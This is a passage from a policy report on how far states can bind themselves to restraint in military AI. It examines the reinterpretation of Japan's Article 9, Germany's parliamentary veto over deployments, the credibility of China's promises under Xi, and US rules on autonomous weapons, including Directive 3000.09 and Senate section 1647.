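When the Police Reserve became the Self-Defense Forces in 1954, the government had to explain how they could be legal. It told the Diet that Article 9 didn't stop Japan from defending itself. Japan could use force if it was under attack, if nothing else would stop the attack, and if it used only the minimum force necessary. The government likewise held that forces counted as "war potential" only if they exceeded the minimum needed for self-defense.

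The condition about an attack on Japan was fairly firm, because anyone could see whether one had happened. The limit to the minimum force necessary for self-defense was much looser, because it depended on what other countries had, and the government accepted that it would change with military technology. In 1978 the government's lawyers told the Diet that the constitution didn't rule out possessing nuclear weapons. If a law allowed only the AI capabilities "necessary" for defense, what it allowed could expand in the same way.

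These lawyers work in the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks bills before they reach the Diet and answers legal questions there on the cabinet's behalf. Its opinions don't bind the cabinet, but Yamamoto says governments had always followed them. The bureau mattered so much because the courts mostly avoided ruling on Article 9.

The leading case began when protesters entered an American air base at Sunagawa, near Tokyo, in 1957. In March 1959 a trial court acquitted seven of them because it thought the American troops were "war potential" that Article 9 banned. The government appealed straight to the Supreme Court of Japan, which reversed the ruling that December. In *Judgment upon case of the so-called "SUNAKAWA CASE"*, the court held that Japan kept its right of self-defense and that foreign troops weren't Japan's own war potential. It also held that the security treaty with the United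 States was so political that courts should review it only if it was "obviously unconstitutional", and otherwise leave the question to the cabinet, the Diet and ultimately the voters. According to *Article 9 in the Post-Sunakawa World* (2017), all fifteen justices agreed that Japan could defend itself and make treaties for mutual security.

The judges may have been less detached than this suggests. The Japan Times describes telegrams in which the American ambassador urged Japan's foreign minister to bypass the appeals court and later reported that the chief justice had privately told him the case would get priority.

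The judges left open whether Japan could have forces of its own, and the Supreme Court still hasn't decided. In 1973 a court in Sapporo ruled the Self-Defense Forces unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court ended that case in 1982 because the plaintiffs no longer had standing.

### Four policies with weaker legal foundations

Governments added four more specific limits. Yamamoto credits Article 9 with the last three in the table, but none of the four appears in the article's text.

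| Limit | Legal form | Adopted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collective self-defense | Government's interpretation of the constitution | 1972, restated 1981 | Cabinet changed it in 2014 |
| Military spending within 1% of national product | Cabinet decision | 1976 | Cabinet dropped it in 1987 |
| No possessing, making or admitting nuclear weapons | Prime minister's statement, then Diet resolution | 1967, 1971 | Cabinet considering an exception in late 2026 |
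| Limits on arms exports | Prime minister's statement, later cabinet policy | 1967, tightened 1976 | Cabinet loosened them in 2014 and allowed lethal exports in principle in 2026 |

Collective self-defense means using force to help another country that is under attack. The ban on it had the strongest legal basis of the four, because the government said the constitution itself imposed it. In 1983 the head of the Legislation Bureau told the Diet that Japan would have to amend the constitution to lift the ban.

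The spending ceiling was a formal rule for only about ten years, but spending stayed close to 1% for more than three decades afterwards, so something other than the rule must have kept it there.

The non-nuclear principles had the opposite problem, since the rule survived but practice departed from it. Lu (2026), in *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles*, a hostile column from China's state news agency, cites a finding by Japan's own Foreign Ministry panel that Tokyo secretly agreed during the Cold War to let American ships carrying nuclear weapons visit its ports under certain conditions. Yamamoto explains that the government publicly argued that no nuclear weapons could have entered Japan, because Washington had to consult Tokyo first and had never done so.

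A foreign government that relied on Japan's published non-nuclear principles would have been wrong for years. The bans on possessing and making nuclear weapons have a firmer legal basis, because Japan has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a 1955 statute limits its nuclear program to peaceful purposes. But neither the treaty nor the statute stops an ally from bringing its own nuclear weapons into Japan.

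### The cabinet changes the interpreter, then the interpretation

Shinzo Abe, who became prime minister for the second time in December 2012, first tried to make the constitution easier to amend. He proposed letting a simple majority in each house call a referendum, but dropped the idea after the opposition and the public reacted badly. He then turned to reinterpreting Article 9, which required neither a supermajority nor a referendum.

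In August 2013 Abe appointed Ichiro Komatsu, the ambassador to France, to head the Legislation Bureau. Until then, the deputy chief had normally succeeded the chief. Every earlier chief had risen through the bureau's ranks and believed that Article 9 forbade collective self-defense, according to The Japan Times' *Legislation bureau chief Abe's window to collective defense* (2013). Komatsu had publicly disagreed with that position, as the political scientist Wakefield notes. The previous chief, whom Abe moved to the Supreme Court, told reporters there that changing the interpretation would be difficult.

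Komatsu resigned because of illness in May 2014. His deputy, a career official, succeeded him and accepted the change. Yamamoto thinks that if the deputy had refused, Abe would probably have brought in another outsider. The law let Abe choose whom he liked, so he had broken only a custom.

He also needed the consent of Komeito, the junior party in his coalition. Komeito (2015) takes credit for making him rule out using force purely to defend another country. The Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research says that opposition within the party helps explain why the cabinet kept the words "collective self-defense" out of the decision's title.

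The cabinet adopted the new interpretation on July 1, 2014. Japan could now use force after an attack on a country with which it has close ties, if that attack threatened Japan's own survival and put its people's basic rights in clear danger. As before, Japan could use force only when it had no other means, and only the minimum necessary. The cabinet said in its *Cabinet Decision on Development of Seamless Security Legislation* (Prime Minister of Japan and His Cabinet, 2014) that it was keeping the "basic logic" of a 1972 government document, which had used that logic to conclude that collective self-defense was unconstitutional. The cabinet reversed that conclusion on the ground that the world had become more dangerous.

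The military still needed statutes to act on the new interpretation, and the government sent bills to the Diet in May 2015. In June, three constitutional scholars, including one invited by Abe's own Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), told a Diet commission that the bills were unconstitutional. In a newspaper survey of 122 constitutional scholars, 1.6% thought the bills were constitutional. The LDP's vice president cited the Sunagawa judgment to defend the bills. Lawyers who had defended the Sunagawa protesters objected that the case concerned only American troops, as Japan Press Weekly's *Top court ruling on 'Sunagawa case'* (2015) reported. The Diet passed the bills on September 19 after more than 200 hours of debate, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Japan's Security Policy* (2026). Citizens later brought more than 20 lawsuits against the laws without success.

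Umemoto, in *Collective Self Defense and Japan's Security Policy*, calls the result only a "peripheral adjustment", which fairly describes what Japan may now do. Yamamoto also rejects the charge that Abe caused a constitutional crisis, and calls many earlier interpretations "strained and acrobatic" too. But a foreign government should care about how the change happened as well as its size. Japanese officials said in 1983 that only an amendment could lift the ban, but a cabinet lifted it 31 years later without one.

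### New missiles under an old interpretation

In December 2022, Fumio Kishida's cabinet approved three security documents that committed Japan to acquiring "counterstrike" missiles, which can hit bases on an enemy's territory once an attack has begun. The government did not need to reinterpret Article 9, because it had told the Diet in 1956 that such strikes could be legal if there was no other defense against incoming missiles. For 66 years it chose not to buy weapons for that purpose, so neighbors who credited Article 9 with keeping Japanese missiles away from their territory were relying on government policy.

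The same documents set a target of 2% of GDP for defense-related spending by fiscal 2027. Sanae Takaichi, prime minister since October 2025, met it two years early, according to Xinhua's *Japan's ruling LDP calls for defense spending hike* (2026).

Japan's government is considering spending 56.3 trillion yen on defense over the next five-year plan, compared with 43 trillion in the current one, according to Japanese press accounts cited by Li (2026) in *Japan pushes for substantial increase in defense spending*. The Finance Ministry's proposed range of 50 to 60 trillion yen would be less than 2% of GDP, while 吴 (2026), in *日政府被曝或将防卫相关经费提至占国内生产总值约3%*, reports that defense-related spending could reach about 3%.

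### Where the limits stand in late 2026

Amendment is closer than ever but still uncertain. The LDP alone won two-thirds of the lower house in February 2026, but the governing coalition lacks even a majority in the upper house, and its two parties disagree about the text. Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026) explains that the LDP would keep Article 9 and add a clause mentioning the Self-Defense Forces. Its partner, the Japan Innovation Party, would delete the ban on war potential and establish a national defense force. Voters could also reject an amendment. Sakaiya (2026), in *Rethinking Japan’s Constitution for a New Era*, finds that they broadly support the military buildup but don't share the LDP's view that Article 9 needs amending.

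The cabinet can change the other limits without facing these obstacles. The leading option for the three non-nuclear principles is to keep their wording but allow nuclear weapons into Japan in emergencies, according to Xinhua's *Japan mulls allowing nuclear weapons entry in emergencies in security policy review* (2026), which cites Japan's Kyodo News. The cabinet plans to decide by the end of the year.

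Japan's limits on arms exports depended heavily on one party, Komeito. Until April 2026 Japan allowed exports of finished military equipment mainly for five purposes: rescue, transport, warning, surveillance and minesweeping. Komeito, which was wary of arms exports, left the governing coalition in October 2025, and about six months later the cabinet changed the rules to allow lethal exports. It may now also delete a statement from the export rules that Japan won't become a military power that threatens others. An official quoted in Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026) said the wording dated from the coalition with Komeito. Holders of English government debt had a similar experience when the Whigs lost power in 1710.

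### How other governments read the limit

American governments have mostly treated Article 9 as an obstacle. Vice President Richard Nixon said in Tokyo in 1953 that disarming Japan had been a mistake. Washington pressed Japan to do more during the 1991 Gulf War and welcomed the changes of 2014 and 2022. It now wants allies to spend 3.5% of GDP on defense, and in *Pentagon Official Calls for Higher Japan Defense Spending* (2026) a US official warns Japan not to "fall behind".

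China's view of Japanese military power has changed with its interests. In 1971 Premier Zhou Enlai warned the Americans about Japanese militarism. By 1980 Beijing was more worried about the Soviet Union, and a senior Chinese general told a visiting Japanese politician that Japan could afford to spend 2% of its national product on defense. Article 9's wording had not changed between those years. China criticized the decisions of 2014 and 2022. China Military's *The expansionist essence of Japan's revision of the 'Three Security Documents'* (2026) quotes the Chinese Foreign Ministry accusing Tokyo of trying to "chip away" at its constitutional constraints.

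*When Japan's promise of peace loses its credibility* (CGTN, 2026), a Chinese state television commentary, accepts that Japan is a democracy where many citizens openly oppose changing Article 9, but still argues that Japan's neighbors should stay vigilant. Chinese officials may privately be less alarmed than state media, but the argument suggests that visible domestic opposition does little to reassure a rival if the opposition keeps losing.

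In 2014 South Korea's government said that Japan couldn't exercise collective self-defense in matters affecting the Korean peninsula without Seoul's request or consent, and in 2022 it demanded a similar say over counterstrikes there. The Korea Daily's *Japan nuclear policy* (2026) describes the plan to admit American nuclear weapons to Japan as the end of a 59-year taboo.

### Would Japan have held back anyway?

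The Self-Defense Forces have never fought a war, but that is weak evidence that Article 9 kept Japan out of war if the country had other reasons to stay at peace.

Public opinion is probably the strongest rival explanation. Most Japanese people have long accepted the Self-Defense Forces while opposing the removal of Article 9's second paragraph. Public opposition stopped Abe from changing the amendment procedure in 2013, but large protests didn't stop the security laws in 2015. This is because voters can veto a constitutional amendment but not a new interpretation of the existing text. Opinion and law therefore worked together, and opinion was most effective where the constitution gave it a formal role.

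Japan could exercise military restraint because US forces protected it, but the alliance doesn't explain why Japan so often turned down American requests. South Korea, another ally with American troops on its soil, sent about 300,000 soldiers in total to the Vietnam War, while Japan sent none. The comparison is imperfect because South Korea had its own reasons to go, including money and fear of losing American protection. But Article 9 gave Japanese leaders a way to refuse without looking disloyal, and they still use it. When Donald Trump pressed allies to send warships to the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, the defense minister answered that Japan would consider what its domestic law allowed, as AFP's *Japan undecided on sending military to Hormuz* (2026) reported.

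Economic priorities fit the spending record best. Postwar leaders wanted to rebuild the economy first, which would explain why spending stayed near 1% long after the ceiling ended. But the export limits cost Japanese companies business, and a ban on collective self-defense saves little money in peacetime.

Article 9 seems to have had some effect of its own, mainly by making each military expansion slower and more public. Japan relaxed most of the limits after China and North Korea had become more threatening, when keeping them would have been riskier for Japan. Japan's neighbors had decades to adjust, but a rival that fears a sudden AI advantage may not have that much time.

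### Germany put the veto in parliament

Germany also adopted constitutional limits on its military after the war, but its judges were willing to enforce them. In the early 1990s the government sent forces to support missions over Bosnia and in Somalia. Two parties in the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, challenged the deployments in court, including the Free Democrats, who were part of the government. German law allows parliamentary groups to sue to defend parliament's rights, so the parties avoided the problems with standing that American legislators face.

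In July 1994 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that German forces could join armed missions abroad under NATO or the UN, but only with the Bundestag's consent, normally in advance. In an emergency the government may act first, but it must then ask for approval and withdraw the troops if the Bundestag refuses. The judges derived this rule from the constitution as a whole, since no provision states it explicitly. Their reinterpretation gave the Bundestag a veto, whereas Abe's cabinet used reinterpretation to loosen a limit.

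The court enforced the requirement in 2008, when it ruled that the government should have sought the Bundestag's approval before German crews joined NATO surveillance flights over Turkey in 2003. Japan's 2015 laws also require the Diet's prior approval in principle before the military uses force to help another country. A later Diet could remove that rule by ordinary statute, but the Bundestag can't remove the German rule that way because it comes from the constitution.

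The Bundestag has approved almost every mission it has voted on, because the majority that votes on missions usually supports the government. The requirement still constrains the government to some extent. In November 2001, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder had to stake his office on a vote of confidence to get his own coalition to back sending troops against terrorism after the September 11 attacks, and he won with only two votes to spare. But the rule was designed for sending soldiers abroad. It is harder to apply to a cyberattack that a few specialists launch from a base in Germany, and a coercive use of AI might be much more like such a cyberattack than a troop deployment.

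## Can authoritarian states bind themselves?

A deal on AI restraint would probably need promises from China as well as the United States, and China could one day lead in AI. China has no competitive national elections, opposition party or independent courts to punish a leader who breaks a promise. Many autocrats still depend on people who can remove them, which can make some of their promises believable. But those promises mostly protect regime insiders, and Xi Jinping has weakened much of what used to constrain a Chinese leader.

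### Leaders whom insiders can remove

In October 1964 senior Soviet officials deposed Nikita Khrushchev. They had first secured the cooperation of the KGB, the secret police, which he didn't personally control, and nearly all of them kept their posts afterwards. Jessica Weeks (2008) argues that autocrats whom insiders can remove face audience costs, much as elected leaders do. For this to happen, insiders must be able to organize against the leader and expect to survive his fall, and foreign governments must be able to see that he is vulnerable. These conditions fail in a personalist regime, where one person controls the security services and decides who gets high office.

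Weeks tested this on military disputes between 1946 and 1999. If a government's threats are credible, the countries it threatens should respond with military action less often. She estimated the chance of such a response after allowing for military power, geography, alliances and the issue in dispute.

| Government that started the dispute | Chance that the target responded militarily |
|---|---|
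| Established democracy | About 27% |
| Single-party regime | About 27% |
| Monarchy in which the ruling family shares power | About 27% |
| Military regime | About 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

Single-party states did as well as democracies, so the usual democratic advantage seems to come from grouping all autocracies together. But many of these disputes involved no real coercive threat, which is the weakness Downes and Sechser identified. Weeks also infers audience costs from the type of regime. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* objects that scholars have had no way to measure these costs separately, so they haven't directly tested whether institutions produce them.

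Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez (2014) studied cooperation instead of threats and found single-party regimes more cooperative than personalist ones. Cooperation is closer to promise-keeping than threats are, but autocracies may cooperate because they want the same thing, in which case they have little need to bind themselves. Cottiero and Haggard (2021), for instance, describe research showing that authoritarian governments act together to reduce the prospects for democracy.

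### Why a ruler might want a court that can depose him

A leader fighting for power has to promise his supporters rewards, but once he has won, he can keep the money for himself. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, shows that supporters who foresee this won't fight for him. A leader who accepts some limits can therefore raise a larger force than one who accepts none.

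In Myerson's numerical example, the ruler collects 90 units of revenue in each period and faces a challenger once every five periods on average. Each side has 30 captains, and the ruler must spend 75 of his 90 units to make it worth their while to fight. His choice depends on what the captains can do if he cheats them:

| What the captains can do | Value to the ruler of paying them | Value to the ruler of cheating them |
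|---|---|---|
| Refuse to fight for him next time | 100 | 360 |
| Remove him at once | 100 | 0 |

In the first case, the ruler will cheat because he can keep all the revenue until the next challenger arrives. The captains know this, so none of them joins him. In the second case, he pays them. Myerson concludes that a strong ruler needs a court or council where his supporters learn how he treats each of them and can act together against him. If they only deal with him individually, the ruler in this example can't recruit anyone once his rivals have more than about 12 captains.

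A ruling party can play the same role. Gehlbach and Keefer (2007), in *Investment Without Democracy*, ask why officials and investors in some dictatorships risk their money when the ruler could seize it. They argue that party members can see how leaders treat other members, so leaders can't rob many of them without provoking joint resistance.

The main case is China after Mao Zedong. During the Cultural Revolution, Mao used the Red Guards, who were outside the party hierarchy, to attack his opponents within it. Deng Xiaoping later introduced rules for evaluating and promoting officials, and more of them gained access to internal news reports. Local officials began reinvesting the profits of township and village enterprises, although no formal guarantee stopped higher authorities from taxing the gains away. Average incomes grew by less than 2.5% a year between 1952 and 1980, then roughly three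 times as fast in the years that followed. Market reforms explain much of this growth, but not why officials trusted the reforms to last.

Neither theory gives foreigners much protection. Gehlbach and Keefer's model requires the mechanism to protect the party elite and not outsiders, because a ruler who promised to spare everyone would gain too much by breaking his word. In Myerson's model, captains remove a ruler who fails to pay them, but they might share in what he takes from another country.

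Regime insiders could still object to a breach that risked a disastrous war, but they can also punish restraint. After the Cuban missile crisis, Western newspapers reported that Khrushchev faced criticism at home for withdrawing the missiles.

### Protests as a signal to foreigners

Chinese leaders can also show foreign governments how much pressure they face from the public. In 1999, after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade, the authorities allowed anti-American demonstrations. In 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, the authorities stopped such demonstrations. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that both choices were informative, because protests can turn against the government and are hard to repress. Allowing them shows resolve and makes it harder for the government to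 back down.

Stopping protests is the more relevant signal for a promise of restraint. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2014), in a summary of Weiss's later book, describes repression as a credible signal of reassurance. It keeps the government free to compromise. But that freedom also means the signal doesn't bind the government for long, since the police can allow the next protest. And nationalist protesters usually want the government to be tougher, so they would be poorly suited to enforcing a promise to spare a rival.

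### When the leader stops needing his allies

The most damaging objection is that these institutions may work only while the leader is too weak to ignore them. Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, argue that allies can hold a dictator to a power-sharing deal only if they could plausibly overthrow him. Councils and legislatures help because they let allies check what he is doing. If he claims there is less money to share this year, for example, they can verify it rather than having to trust him or rebel. With these institutions, a deal can survive a moderate shift of power toward the ruler that would otherwise have ended it, but not a large one.

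The Soviet Politburo is their clearest example. It worked as a collective leadership until Stalin's purges of 1936–38 made him too strong for his colleagues to remove. Its formal rules barely changed after that, but Stalin decided who attended, what they discussed and when they met. The meetings often took place late at night and without records. When his health declined and he spent more time away from Moscow, his colleagues went back to regular procedures and met about 40 times a year.

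Boix and Svolik also compare dictatorships since 1950. Each year, a dictator without a legislature had about a 1 in 8 chance of creating one in a country with a diversified economy, compared with 1 in 28 where exports came from a single product. They reason that a ruler who controls one valuable resource needs fewer allies. Export concentration is an indirect measure of that need, and they found no clear effect for oil, where the effect should have been easiest to see.

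The example of the Politburo gives foreign governments a reason not to rely on written rules. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain a dictator only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, so that potential challengers gain power of their own. To judge whether a dictator is constrained, a rival state would need to know who commands troops, controls appointments and receives intelligence, and much of this is secret.

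### China after term limits

China's 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms. On March 11, 2018, the National People's Congress, the national legislature, deleted the limit by 2,958 votes to 2, two weeks after the party made the proposal public. Xi began a third term in 2023. He was able to get the constitution changed, which Abe never managed in Japan.

China's term limit applied to the presidency, but a Chinese leader's power comes from heading the Communist Party and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Neither of those posts had a formal term limit. Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao still gave up the party leadership after two full terms, largely because other senior figures expected them to, while Xi Jinping has stayed on. This fits Boix and Svolik's argument that such a limit lasts only as long as others can enforce it.

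Purges in the military have since removed people who might have checked Xi Jinping. Six officers joined Xi on the Central Military Commission in 2022. By the end of January 2026, the authorities had dismissed or begun investigating five of them, including Zhang Youxia, the most senior general. Officials usually cited corruption, but the army's newspaper also accused Zhang of undermining the chairman's authority over the commission.

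Weeks treats repeated purges as one sign by which outsiders can tell that a leader answers to nobody. Before a purge, though, outsiders may have little idea who is stronger. In 2025, for example, some commentators outside China speculated that Zhang had become more powerful than Xi.

Scholars increasingly describe China as moving toward personalist rule. Egorov and Sonin (2024) write that its government has eliminated restrictions on the paramount leader's power. Economists writing in 2025 about the harms of personalist rule likewise name Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin as autocrats who have systematically removed institutional checks. If these scholars are right, Weeks's encouraging result for single-party regimes and Gehlbach and Keefer's account of a party that protected its members may no longer apply to China.

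### A legislature that ratifies treaties but doesn't refuse

On paper, Chinese law makes treaties harder to leave than American practice does. The constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress the power to ratify and end important treaties. A 1990 law requires the government to follow essentially the same procedure for leaving a treaty as for joining it, which is the mirror rule Koh wants for the United States.

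But the party controls who sits in the congress, and the full congress has never voted down a leadership proposal. The Standing Committee has been slightly less obedient on domestic matters. In April 1999 a fuel tax measure fell one vote short there, though it passed that October. The committee hasn't ratified the nuclear test ban treaty, which China signed in 1996, or the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, which China signed in 1998, almost certainly because the leadership doesn't want them ratified.

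*Keep Your Enemies Closer* proposes that even an autocracy's legislature can create audience costs if its members have to compete for their seats. That condition fits China's National People's Congress poorly, because lower-level congresses elect its members from lists vetted by the party. A ratification vote would still make a promise public and formal, but it wouldn't give Washington reason to believe that anyone could stop Xi from abandoning it.

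### The nuclear promise of 1964

On October 16, 1964, China tested its first nuclear weapon and promised never to be the first to use one "at any time and under any circumstances". Every Chinese leader since Mao has kept the policy, and the government repeated it in a white paper on arms control in November 2025. By comparison, the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty after 30 years.

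No Chinese statute contains the promise, and the legislature has no vote on changing it. The main exception is a 2001 friendship treaty with Russia, ratified by the Standing Committee, in which the two countries repeat the promise to each other. For everyone else, the promise remains a declaration that the leadership could withdraw or reinterpret by itself.

China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first has probably lasted largely because of party control and military weakness. Taylor Fravel shows in *Active Defense* (2019) that top party leaders never delegated nuclear strategy to the generals. For decades China also had few warheads and stored most of them apart from the missiles. Using one first against the Soviet Union or the United States would have been close to suicidal, so China gave up very little by promising not to.

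China now gives up more by keeping its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The Pentagon's estimate of China's warhead stockpile rose from the low 200s in 2020 to the low 600s in 2024. China has also built large fields of missile silos and is working on the ability to launch after it detects an incoming attack. Both are compatible with the promise, since a country that expects to be hit first has good reason to want them, but they would also be useful to a country that meant to break it. The Pentagon judged in its 2024 report that Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the party's survival.

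Most of China's sixty-year record dates from before these changes, when it had little to gain by breaking the promise.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The second promise is much newer, dating from November 16, 2024, when Xi and Joe Biden affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It isn't a treaty, neither legislature voted on it, and it doesn't provide for inspections. An inspector could count missile silos in a satellite photograph, but couldn't use one to tell how much a command system relies on software.

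China's domestic AI rules don't let foreigners enforce the statement either. The best reason to believe it is probably Xi's own interest in control. The party has always insisted on commanding the military, and a leader who removes his top generals for challenging his authority is unlikely to hand a launch decision to a machine. That makes the promise fairly believable, but also shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, because Xi promised something he already had reason to do.

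His interest could change if he feared an attack that would kill China's leaders before they could respond. Similar fears led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter, a partly automated system meant to ensure retaliation after such a strike. Human operators kept a role in Perimeter, which shows how much people can disagree about what "human control" means.

### How each country looks to the other

Chinese officials who made a deal with Barack Obama then had to work with Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Trump again, while American officials faced Xi Jinping throughout. Biden left office nine weeks after meeting Xi in Lima. Beijing could reasonably consider a promise from Xi more reliable than one from a president who will soon be gone, and Iran's experience with the nuclear deal supports that view.

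The pattern goes beyond these two countries. Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues, in *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership*, note that several democracies have wavered in their support for international organizations while authoritarian states have increased their commitments. But joining or staying in an organization is a fairly easy test, especially for a government that can ignore the rules it dislikes.

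Washington would probably worry more about what happens if Xi changes his mind. American checks often fail, but a foreign government can at least watch Congress, the courts and the press try to use them. In China, it might not learn of a dispute until a general stops appearing in official photographs.

Patell and Guest describe two problems, changing intentions and changing power, and continuity in leadership helps only with the first. If a large AI advantage tempted a long-serving leader to break a promise, constraints on that leader would matter more than continuity. American elections have the opposite weakness, because although they can remove a president who wants to break a promise, they can also bring one to power.

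International ties may partly hold China to its promises where its own institutions can't. Mazumder (2017), in *Autocracies and the International Sources of Cooperation*, finds that autocracies become less likely to start military disputes as they become more central in the network of trade agreements. Such ties would probably restrain a country with a modest AI lead more than one with an overwhelming lead.

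Even China's continuity of leadership will end, and nobody knows when. Xi is 73 and has named no successor. The next party congress, due in 2027, could give him another term or begin a transfer of power, and foreign governments can learn little from Chinese law about which will happen.

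## What do laws on military and coercive AI forbid?

A foreign government can learn more from American law on military AI than from Chinese law, because most of the American law is public. If the United States had a large lead in AI, its existing and proposed AI laws would not stop a president from using that lead to disable a rival's nuclear forces, or from threatening to do so to win a dispute. These laws mostly regulate how the military builds, tests and operates its weapons, and a commander could follow all of them while coercing another country.

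### A directive the Pentagon can rewrite

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, an internal policy that the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input once activated. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most of these weapons before development begins and again before the military fields them.

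The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or define "appropriate". It binds the Defense Department but not the CIA. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, though not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities, so it wouldn't cover an AI-run cyberattack on a rival's nuclear command network.

The officials bound by the directive can also change it. On June 5, 2026, President Trump told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update the directive within 90 days, as Small Wars Journal (2026) reported. That deadline was September 3, so the 2023 terms may already be out of date. A December 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of any change, but the change doesn't need Congress's approval.

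### What Congress has enacted

Congress sets military policy each year in a National Defense Authorization Act. The act for fiscal 2025 requires the Pentagon to send the defense committees a list, each year through 2029, of the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved or exempted from review. The act also sets a US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons requires positive human action. It attaches no penalty or procedure to that policy.

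The act for fiscal 2026 created an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials to develop policy on advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence. It also required a standard method for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. LawAI, a legal research institute, counts both among the act's most notable AI provisions. The act's clearest AI ban keeps software from the Chinese company DeepSeek and similar suppliers off Pentagon systems. Neither act limits how the military may use AI against other countries.

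### The Senate committee's bill

On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a much more detailed set of rules as part of its fiscal 2027 defense bill. The vote was 18 to 9, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the rules as the committee's first attempt to regulate in this area. The main provision is section 1647 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026).

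Section 1647 first makes it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities", with appropriate human oversight. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the committee as largely endorsing the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons.

The secretary of defense would have to ensure that commanders keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. As far as practicable, operators must be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon must keep records of how it chose its targets. Officials would review each system before development and before fielding. Each approval would last three years and cover similar versions of the system.

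The section is also meant to explain "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it defines two levels of risk instead. A weapon is at Level 1 if a failure would pose little or no danger to people, and at Level 2 if the danger would be moderate or high. The level determines how much testing a weapon needs, but not how long a person must spend on each target or what that person must know.

Three uses of AI would be illegal unless another statute allowed them: deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, certain surveillance of people in the United States, and using lethal force without appropriate human judgment. The nuclear ban would reduce the risk that a software error starts a war. But a president could still follow an AI system's advice to order a first strike, and AI could still choose the targets.

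The exceptions matter more to the rival than the bans. The duties and reviews would not apply to unarmed platforms, systems that aren't weapons, or cyber capabilities "reasonably judged to be non-lethal". That last exception might cover disabling an early-warning network, which might kill nobody. A separate law requires the Pentagon to tell the defense committees about sensitive cyber operations within 48 hours, but doesn't require their consent.

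The definition of an autonomous weapon leaves another gap. It excludes a weapon that homes in on a single target chosen by a person. Tracking down a "target class" that a person chose before launch also isn't enough to make a weapon autonomous. The Pentagon could therefore argue that the rules don't cover a drone sent to find and destroy any missile launcher in an area. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, warns that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning.

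Two clauses near the end could weaken the bans. One limits the section's "requirements" to lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting. A surveillance system is neither, so government lawyers could argue that the surveillance ban doesn't apply to it. A court might reject that reading because the ban would then cover almost nothing. The nuclear ban is less open to this argument, since a nuclear launch is plainly lethal targeting.

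The other clause provides that the section doesn't prevent the lawful use of military capabilities, or the rapid deployment of AI in a national security crisis, conflict or war. It doesn't define a crisis or specify who decides that one exists. It adds that the rules are meant to last only until the technology needs less oversight, but gives no end date.

| | Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Senate committee's section 1647 |
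|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The Defense Department | The secretary of defense |
| What is forbidden | Developing or fielding most autonomous weapons without senior review | The same, plus the three banned uses |
| Main exceptions | Cyber capabilities; waiver for urgent military need | Non-lethal cyber capabilities; rapid deployment in a crisis |
| When it lapses | When the department replaces it | No date, but meant to be temporary |
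| Who sees compliance | The department, with an annual list for Congress | The defense committees, through yearly reports until 2037 |
| Who can repeal it | The department | Congress, by another statute |

Section 1647 sets no penalty and gives nobody a right to sue. It would create a central record of failures and near misses, but classification rules would apply to that record, so a foreign government would probably see very little of it.

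The committee's bans leave out the formal waiver in an earlier bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin, and Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) considers them stronger for that reason. But Slotkin's bill would let the secretary waive the ban on lethal force only in "extraordinary circumstances", and only for a weapon that makes no more errors than a trained person, while the committee's crisis clause has no such conditions. A rival might prefer a narrow waiver with a clear test to a vague clause that the Pentagon can use without announcing it.

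### The rival bills and the House

The committee based its text largely on the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill also had an exception for weapons that no human continuously monitors, but the committee removed it. Under the exception, the secretary would have had to find such a weapon safer than supervised alternatives and then give the congressional defense committees 30 days to object. The 30-day period would have given legislators a say before deployment, although a 1983 Supreme Court ruling makes vetoes by a single committee legally doubtful.

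Other bills go further in some ways. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would ban AI from nuclear targeting as well as from launch decisions, which would matter more to a rival that fears a planned first strike. It would also require operators to send uncertain AI outputs for further human review. But it would let the Pentagon delay telling Congress about some systems when disclosure might harm national security.

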